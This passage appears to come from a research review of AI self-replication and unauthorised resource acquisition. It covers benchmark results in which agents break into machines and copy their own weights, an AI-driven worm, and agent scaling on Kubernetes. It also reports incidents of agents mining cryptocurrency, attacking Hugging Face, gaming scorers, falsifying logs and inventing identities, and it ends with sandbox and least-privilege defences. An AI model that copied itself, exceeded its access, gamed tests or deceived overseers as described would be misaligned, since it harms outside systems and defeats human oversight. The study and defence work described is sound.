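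Like pass@10, that count is the same whether a model succeeds once in ten trials or seven times. Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion) each succeeded seven times, but with only ten trials their true success rates could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. More capable models generally did better. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, was 0.69, and no model that scored below 39 succeeded.

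The researchers had done part of the work in advance. They put the login details in the agent's instructions, and the agent's folder contained its weights, its code and scripts for starting the model. They deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent still had to notice what was missing. But much of the task was finding the right script and getting it to run.

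Pan and colleagues say their result contradicts those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on parts of the process and reported that the models could do few of them. They suspect that the companies failed to elicit their models' full abilities, but say they can't identify the reason because the companies published too little about their harnesses. The ready-made scripts may also explain the difference, since the companies' tests asked agents to install a model other than their own.

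The team also tested Qwen2.5 72B on harder variants. The agent copied itself onto targets with missing software or too little disk space, in some cases by deleting existing files. In another variant, the researchers told it to read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old system, and to keep the system running throughout. It copied itself to another machine. The paper calls this self-exfiltration "without explicit instructions". Nobody mentioned copying, but an order to keep a system running through its own replacement strongly suggests making a copy, and the paper describes only one such trial.

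### Copies without a model

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard test that is also meant to measure whether a copy persists. Its five tasks require the agent to copy its code within a folder, start a new process, leave a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. Eight models attempted each task, and 26 of the 40 model-task pairs succeeded.

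None of the tasks involves model weights. The containers had about 2 GB of memory, far too little for the models in the test, so an agent could copy only its harness. No agent replicated itself by Air and colleagues' definition. The agents also kept no memory from one task to the next. In that respect, SOCK is closer to RepliBench than to the Fudan tests.

Its headline score is hard to interpret. The score combines success, speed, low resource use and few detectable events, then takes a geometric mean across tasks, so one or two very low results drag down the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. The number of tasks passed is more useful. Raizada and colleagues also report that models reached level 2 on scales of replication and persistence that run to 5, but no task in the suite went above level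 2.

### Breaking in first

The agents in the Palisade study had no permission to use the target, so they had to break in. Air and colleagues ran each of their main tests with two containers on a GPU server, joined by an isolated network. One container held the agent, and the other held a web application built for the test with a single deliberate vulnerability. The team told the agent which target to attack but not what the vulnerability was, and instructed it to take control of the machine and set up a working model and harness there. Nobody intervened after that. In total, the team ran more than 1,000 experiments, using 22 versions of the instructions.

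Each run had eight milestones. Four covered the break-in (finding the application, obtaining credentials, logging in and gaining full control of the machine), and four covered the copying (finding the model files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model and getting an answer from it). A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests, whether or not it could go on to attack another machine.

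| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
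| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise within the Claude family is too large to be noise, since the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The 33% results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are imprecise, with intervals of roughly 20% to 50% and 22% to 48%.

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a study of capability, but it raises some of the success rates considerably. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 falls from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19% to 7%. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the runs against its first target, none of the 114 against its second and 78% of the 421 against its third, so nobody could rely on its refusals as a barrier.

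Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4 compares agents that had different jobs. The Qwen agent had to copy its own weights, and it gave that step to a subagent with a fresh prompt. The GPT agent had to install the weights of the larger Qwen model, which are more than twice the size, and it did everything in one session. The Claude agents had the same job as the GPT agents, so comparisons among those six models are sounder.

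### Where the Claude runs failed

The milestones show how far each run got. The table below gives the number of Claude runs that reached each one, leaving out refusals.

| Milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Found the application | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Obtained credentials | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Logged in | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Gained full control | 36 | 37 | 35 |
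| Found the model files | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Got the weights onto the target | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the model | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and found the model files in 35, but it transferred the weights in only eight. It started the model in four of those eight runs and got an answer from it in two, or 6% of all runs.

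With Opus 4.5, the bottleneck moved to the last stage, getting the model to answer. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the model in 26, but got an answer in only six. Opus 4.6 got an answer from 29 of the 34 models it started. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded in about 22 runs, or 60%. Opus 4.6 failed in only seven runs, five of them at the last stage.

Opus 4 had already broken in every time, slightly more often than Opus 4.6, so better hacking contributed nothing to the rise from 6% to 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers link the jump to progress in both hacking and coding. Their milestones support only progress in coding, or more exactly in installing and running software. Opus 4.6 may well be a much better hacker than Opus 4, but these targets were too easy to show it.

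The GPT models followed the same pattern. GPT-5 gained full control in 45 of 47 runs, transferred the weights in 20 and never started the model. GPT-5.4 gained control in 34 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in 29 and started the model in 12, and all 12 responded.

Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble breaking in and gained control in only 28 of 48 runs, but it transferred the weights in 27 of those 28 and produced 16 working copies. Many of the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs failed when it had to hand over to a subagent. It gained control in 30 runs, started the subagent in 15 and produced nine working copies.

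Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to file transfers that timed out or prompts that exceeded the model's maximum length, "rather than capability limits". That seems fair for the timeouts, which a longer time limit might have prevented. The explanation is less convincing for the prompts, because an agent that reaches the maximum length before finishing its task would have the same problem outside the laboratory.

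### Can a copy make another copy?

A copied model that answers requests may still be unable to copy itself again. To test this, the Palisade team saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and ran them against new targets with different vulnerabilities. With refusals again excluded, 9 of 47 runs produced a working copy at the first step, 10 of 114 at the second and 6 of 94 at the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in 900 tries. The team avoided these compounding failures by restarting each step from a saved working copy.

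The researchers also ran one unbroken chain on rented machines. Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada with a single set of instructions and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India, breaking into a different application each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and they then stopped the experiment with the last copy still working. This single run shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. If the model succeeded at each step 33% of the time, as it did against the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts.

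The Decoder describes a public simulator in which Palisade applied its measured success rates and copying times to an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which implies the number doubled about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit, and it holds only if every copy finds new machines as vulnerable as those in the laboratory.

### A worm that looks for its own targets

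A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reported tests of a worm driven by an open-weight model that fits on one A100. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released the worm from a single machine, let it spread through the network on its own for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

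On average, the worm correctly identified a vulnerability on 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. (The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the 31.3 machines on which it had identified a vulnerability.)

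Only 44% of attempts to gain administrator access succeeded, but when one copy of the agent failed on a difficult machine, others tried again. RepliBench could not show whether retrying would make up for frequent failures at single steps, but on this network it did. However, no one was monitoring the network, so failed attempts carried no penalty.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by patching those particular flaws. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) most emphasized that defenders lose this remedy against the Toronto worm, because it works out a different attack for each machine. Using published advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data ended. It was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network.

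Unlike the copies in the Palisade study, the worm's copies in the main runs did not install their own models. They used a shared pool of models that the researchers had already set up, because the team had 30 GPUs for several simulated networks at once. Most copies would have depended on another machine's model anyway, since 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, with GPUs physically attached, and the worm installed a model and launched a copy in 69% of 32 attempts.

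The worm also had help with deployment. The model made so many mistakes installing its own software that the researchers wrote tools to do most of the work, and the model stepped in only when these failed. With the tools, the worm launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The Fudan agents had similar help from their ready-made scripts. In both studies, some human preparation let fairly weak models complete the stage that Opus 4 had failed in most of its runs. A person deliberately releasing an agent could write such tools in advance, but an agent acting on its own would have to write them itself.

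### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the Palisade study is that the targets were too weak. One expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely concede the point. Each application had one simple flaw, and exploiting it gave the agent login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely expose in that way. They reply that hacking ability is improving separately and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in.

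That reply holds for deployment. Opus 4.6 turned 29 of its 35 break-ins (83%) into working copies, and there is no obvious reason why this rate should depend on how hard the break-in was. But the reply does not make the 81% a reliable estimate of what would happen elsewhere. If Opus 4.6 could break into only one real server in a hundred, and everything afterwards went as well as in the laboratory, its overall success rate would be about 0.8%.

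Neither the Palisade targets nor the Toronto network had any defenders. The Toronto machines ran no antivirus or intrusion detection software, and every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. But they also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. They argue that these limits apply to their prototype and not to the kind of threat it represents. That prediction may be right, but they tested neither better worms nor real defences. David Lie, a Toronto professor, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner. He was not directly involved in the work, but he commented on the manuscript.

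Another limitation of the Palisade experiment is that the agents knew which machine to attack, and that machine always had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues say they named the target to keep the agents on the machines meant for the experiment. They expect the shortage of suitable servers to ease as capable models get smaller and GPUs become more common. The worm in the Toronto study found its own targets, but all 33 machines were vulnerable and the researchers had designated five of them as GPU machines. A worm on a real network might have to search through hundreds of well-maintained machines to find one it could enter, and that machine might not be able to run a model.

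In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving files as large as model weights across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI systems. This reply is better than it may seem, because those are also the places with suitable GPUs. The objection has more force on an ordinary office network. The Toronto worm did not need to send weights to machines without GPUs, but the copies there would stop working if they lost contact with the machines that ran the model.

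Some experts were less worried about AI systems than about the people who might use them. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the Palisade agent to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought the more realistic near-term danger was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

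## Do agents take resources nobody gave them?

Most of the agents in these experiments tried to replicate because a researcher had told them to, so the results can't show what an agent would do on its own initiative. To learn whether an agent would take computing power, accounts or permissions unasked, researchers have to give it some other goal and watch what it does, or study cases in which agents unexpectedly went beyond their tasks. Both kinds of evidence have appeared since 2025. Agents have taken access that nobody gave them, though nobody has reported an agent copying a model's weights in any of the real cases.

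### Resources as a means to something else

An agent can seek computing power without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website fast. When traffic rises, another server would help, so an agent that plans competently will consider getting one. Researchers call this an instrumental goal, a goal that an agent pursues because it helps with another. Money, computing power, passwords and permissions help with many goals. So does continuing to run, because a switched-off agent can't finish anything. The worry is that agents with very different assignments will tend to seek the same few things.

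The argument shows what would be useful to an agent but doesn't establish what the agent will do. A well-trained agent might ask for the extra server rather than take it, or keep to a budget that nobody had spelled out. Training can also encourage an agent to take resources without permission, if it rewards finished tasks without any check on how the agent finished them.

In experiments Apollo Research published in 2024, a few models tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server after reading about plans to replace them.

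### Agents in charge of their own service

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, designed a test in which copying itself would be useful to an agent but the instructions never mentioned it. Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of a service on request. Each agent was allowed to make these requests. The team tested 21 model variants, ten times each, in two scenarios.

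In the first test, a flood of requests overloaded the service, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The normal remedy is to add copies of the service. Three running copies were enough, so the researchers counted the trials in which an agent made more than it needed. In the second test, an automated process kept shutting down copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. To fully succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process would not shrink.

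| Model | Made too many copies: overload | Made too many copies: shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives fuller results for the second scenario. It comes from the same laboratory and reports the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. In the second scenario, 18 of the 21 variants made at least one copy, 11 made too many at least once, and eight made too many in at least half of their trials.

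These numbers are weaker evidence that agents take resources nobody gave them than they seem. The instructions told the agent to take "appropriate measures" and set no limit on copies, and the researchers counted a separate deployment as success. A human operator whose service kept disappearing might well start a few extra copies. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a stable new deployment, checked the old one, saw that it was still shrinking and made another. That looks more like a misunderstanding of which number mattered than an attempt to survive.

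A score of zero also doesn't show that a model made no copies. Qwen2.5 72B made copies in 80% of the shutdown trials, but it scored low because its strategy failed: it kept enlarging the deployment that the process was shrinking and never set up a separate one. A model that looked safe in one scenario could look reckless in the other, so neither column should be read as a fixed trait of the model.

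A variant of the overload scenario is better evidence because the researchers told the agent that it was not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. They deliberately made this rule conflict with the task, so an agent had to disobey one or the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still made copies in nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4 made them in all ten, though never more than the task needed. The paper says that the Claude models all complied, but its own table of results shows that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

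Zhang and colleagues then added a threat that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the threat, o4-mini made copies in three of ten trials instead of two, and made too many in two instead of none. None of the other three models made copies in more trials than before. Zhang and colleagues interpret the o4-mini results as a tendency to disregard constraints "when self-preservation is at stake", but differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives very little evidence that agents copy themselves to survive.

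Letting a model reason before it acted may have helped. Qwen3-32B made too many copies in 80% of overload trials with reasoning and 100% without it, and in 40% and 70% of shutdown trials. (Zhang and colleagues print the second pair the other way round, but their risk scores match the order in the laboratory's later report.)

Whether the agents copied any weights depended on the model. The open-weight models ran on the cluster, and each new copy started from a package the researchers had prepared. The closed models' weights stayed on their developers' servers, so a "replica" of Claude or GPT-4o was only a second harness calling the same API.

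### Cryptocurrency mining during training

One of the earliest documented real cases happened during the training of ROME, a model built to run agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the model's development. ROME practised software tasks inside sandboxes and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

During training, an AI agent probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer, and used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been asked to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The team training it began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and when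 the team compared the alerts with the training logs, they found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The paper describing the incident does not mention any copying of weights.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training, but it is unclear what goal the mining served, since cryptocurrency does not help an agent repair software. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, including useless ones, and some of this behavior may have been exploration that happened to resemble things people do with servers. The published account includes no transcripts, episode count or information about where the money went. The diversion of hardware is well supported, but the reason for it remains unknown.

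### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, meant them to work separately, and left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that the company never intended to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

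The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

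The agents got internet access, used other people's accounts and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained some private data and several credentials. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. From July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines used in such tests. OpenAI's account does not mention any copied model weights.

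Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service, and the staff who repaired it did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now uses on agents' reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

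Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate case the day before that announcement. The company had paused a pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His suspicion is fair, because a story about astonishingly capable models also advertises them. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues partly allays it. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they read messages and transcripts that OpenAI had not written for publication. But OpenAI could redact their report, and the volume of material forced them to rely for much of the analysis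 on AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Their remit also excluded the later move into OpenAI's own network by the agents under investigation.

### A test with the internet switched on

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month, which led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute asked agents, using seven different models, to solve a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, taking 19 such actions in total.

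Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs), and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs). The other five models had none. But the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and public messages it left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agents gained accounts and false identities, but AISI reports no copying of weights and no attempt to break out of the sandbox. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Axios' *Safety testers find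 more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

### Forty-four smaller incidents

Most overreach is less dramatic than copying model weights. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and its summary mentions no copied weights. The cases, collected for METR's Frontier Risk Report, span many tasks and degrees of access. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

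Nobody can work out from the list how often agents overreach, because the number of uneventful runs is unknown. Companies that publish more also appear in it more often, so Anthropic's share partly reflects its openness. The list is more useful as evidence about concealment. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped and deceived, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the 44 cases involved an effective attempt to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

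Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents went further, with false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications were small, and in the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer but never about deceiving people. False entries would make monitoring that relies on transcripts less trustworthy whether the target was a scorer or a person.

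### A drive for resources, a score, or a broken test?

These cases have three common explanations: agents may have acquired a general drive for resources, they may have pursued a score too hard, or the tests may have been faulty. More than one can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what agents will do next.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the Hugging Face attack as "unauthorized resource acquisition". That describes the attack correctly, but attributing it to a general drive for resources would take more evidence. An agent with such a drive would gather resources whether or not they helped with its task, and would try to keep itself running. Some transcripts fit the first of these behaviors. OpenAI found agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these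 might be useful to the group.

Agents on the message board repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, which fits badly with the idea that they were bent on their own survival. Some crashed or ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Other agents recruited these volunteers, choosing ones with little of their budget left.

The evidence for score-chasing is much stronger. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The later investigation corrected one detail, finding that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, because they expected it to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained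 by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

AISI gives a similar account of its own case, in which deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted literally and regardless of the consequences.

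OpenAI also found that the habit probably came from training. Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during such a run. This is some of the first direct evidence that training on hard tasks rewards overreach, as Wiblin and others had argued in general terms.

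Faulty tests played a part. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were impossible because the benchmark's developers hadn't realised that the flaw in question couldn't be exploited. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

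But broken tasks explain when agents overreach better than they explain why agents go so far. AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks without knowing it, and an agent that responds by breaking into another company's servers has a fault of its own. Some of the July agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left it alone, so the broken tasks did not force the agents to take part.

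The conditions a model runs under seem to matter about as much as the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it attempts ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). People who use the finished product should therefore see much less of this behaviour than the July runs suggest. Researchers who test a model without that harness and system prompt get the higher rate, and so would a criminal who ran an open-weight model without similar controls.

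The presence of other agents also affects whether an agent takes part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and joined because they thought it would help their peers. Most propensity tests, including the one on the Kubernetes cluster, would have missed this because they test one agent at a time.

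METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the incident, that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start a minimal rogue deployment. The July agents had roughly the expected kind of motive, since they were trying to pass a test and took whatever access seemed likely to help.

If that explanation is right, the absence of copied weights is only mildly reassuring. A second copy of the model would not have helped the agents learn about the scorer, so they had no reason to make one. On the Kubernetes cluster, where more copies did help with the task, most of the models made them without being told to. Researchers told four models to leave the cluster's resources alone, and two of them still made copies in at least nine out of ten trials.

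## How do sandboxes and least privilege limit an agent?

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, even if the agent ignores an instruction to leave resources alone. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Together they can withhold some or all of what an agent needs to replicate: a shell, suitable hardware, model weights and continuing compute.

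### Levels of access

An owner can give an agent access to anything from a text box to a company's cloud account. The table shows what each level of access adds and what the agent still lacks.

| Access | What it adds | What a replicating agent would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Words that a person may act on | All four requirements |
| Shell without a network | Running programs and writing files on one machine | Another machine, and usually the weights |
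| Shell with approved destinations | Software or data from the sites on the list | Other machines to run on, and the weights unless a listed site offers them |
| Stored credentials | Whatever the passwords and keys open, such as code repositories or other servers | Anything the credentials don't cover, which often includes GPUs |
| Administrator rights | Every file and setting on the machine, including any controls that run on it | Hardware beyond that machine |
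| Control of a cloud account | New servers, new credentials and changes to network rules | The weights of a closed model, and money beyond the account's limit |

An agent with a shell but no network may still be able to copy itself if its model's weights are on the same machine. In a 2024 Fudan University study, agents copied themselves within the computer that held their weights and eight A100 GPUs. A closed model's weights are stored elsewhere, so without a network, a copy of the agent's harness would have no model to call.

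Approved destinations differ widely in what they make available to an agent. A server that offers only software packages lets the agent install tools, whereas a public site that hosts open-weight models also lets it download weights. Whoever writes the list of approved destinations therefore has to know what each one serves.

Stored credentials are easy to overlook because they are often in files that the agent can read anyway. They can turn access to one machine into access to many. Control of a cloud account gives an agent the broadest access, and few routine tasks need it. If the agent can also download an open-weight model, the remaining limits are the money in the account and the owner's or provider's power to close it.

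### Containers and virtual machines

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software the institute released in August 2025 for testing agents, and sorts isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use. Host isolation keeps the model away from the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems.

Many developers use containers to isolate an agent from the host machine. A container gives a group of programs its own files and network settings, but the programs still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and what each program may do. Sharing the kernel lets containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the kernel may expose the host and every other container on it.

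A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so an agent with administrator rights inside one controls that kernel but not the host's. To reach the host, the agent would also have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The separation is imperfect because virtual machines still share physical hardware and a hypervisor.

*Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026), a course guide, recommends containers for ordinary build jobs and disposable data, and virtual machines for riskier code or code from many untrusted users. It places application kernels, which put a kernel-like layer around a container, between the two. Stronger isolation takes longer to start and costs more to run. AISI's toolkit also uses containers for most tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

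Host isolation stops an agent from reaching anything outside its workspace on the same hardware, such as saved passwords, GPUs or someone else's model. It restricts only the parts of the agent that run inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the file tools and some add-ons run directly on the user's computer. To confine all of them, a user has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

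### Networks closed by default

A network closed by default refuses every connection its owner has not approved. This can prevent an agent from downloading weights or reaching another machine, both of which are steps in replication. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of approved destinations where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Their ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

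Egress control limits where data leaving the network may go, what it may contain and how fast it may flow. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any permitted outgoing connection can still leak whatever the agent can read, so the owner also has to restrict which files the agent can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both restrictions are needed. Without network restrictions, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and without file restrictions, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

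It is hard to close the network completely when the harness runs inside the sandbox, because the harness has to send prompts to the model. In the tests for *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, each agent's container held the files for its current task and none of the answers. But the researchers had to leave a network connection open so that the agent could call GPT-5.5. They told the agent not to make other network calls, and they acknowledge that this was not network isolation. AISI's toolkit avoids the problem by running the harness outside the sandbox and sending commands in. The sandbox then needs a network only if the task does.

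### Credentials, quotas, approval and logs

An agent that works under a developer's login can do anything the developer can. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote, recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. A narrow credential keeps the agent out of other systems, and a short-lived one ends its access even if nobody revokes it. The agencies also advise preventing agents from changing their own privileges and checking permission at every request, since a decision made at start-up can become outdated.

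In one of the agencies' scenarios, excess permissions help an outside attacker. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's access. The resulting payments look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent approved them.

Quotas cap an agent's processes, memory, disk space, running time or spending. They work regardless of why the agent wants more. In the overload test on the Kubernetes cluster, a cap of three copies would have stopped any agent from making too many. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, an enforced spending limit of $50 would cover 25 to 50 hours of renting an A100, so a replicator could start but could not continue after that.

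Human approval means that a person must authorize an agent's action before the agent carries it out. The agencies want it for actions where mistakes could cause serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. They add that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt its own actions.

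Logs let people discover and reconstruct a replication attempt, provided the agent can't alter them, but they don't block any step of it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the records because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. This precaution helped in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

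### One coding agent, set up two ways

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. A developer could run the agent on a laptop under their own account, which takes no preparation. Or the company could work out what the task needs (the code, some software packages and a way to submit the fix) and give the agent only that.

| | Developer's full permissions | Only what the task needs |
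|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything on the laptop, including saved keys | One copy of the billing code, in a new virtual machine |
| Network | The internet and the office network | An internal server with approved packages |
| Credentials | The developer's logins for code, databases and the cloud | A token that can submit one proposed change and expires after two hours |
| Administrator rights | On the laptop | Only inside the virtual machine, which the company deletes afterwards |
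| Cloud account | Can rent servers, including ones with GPUs | None |
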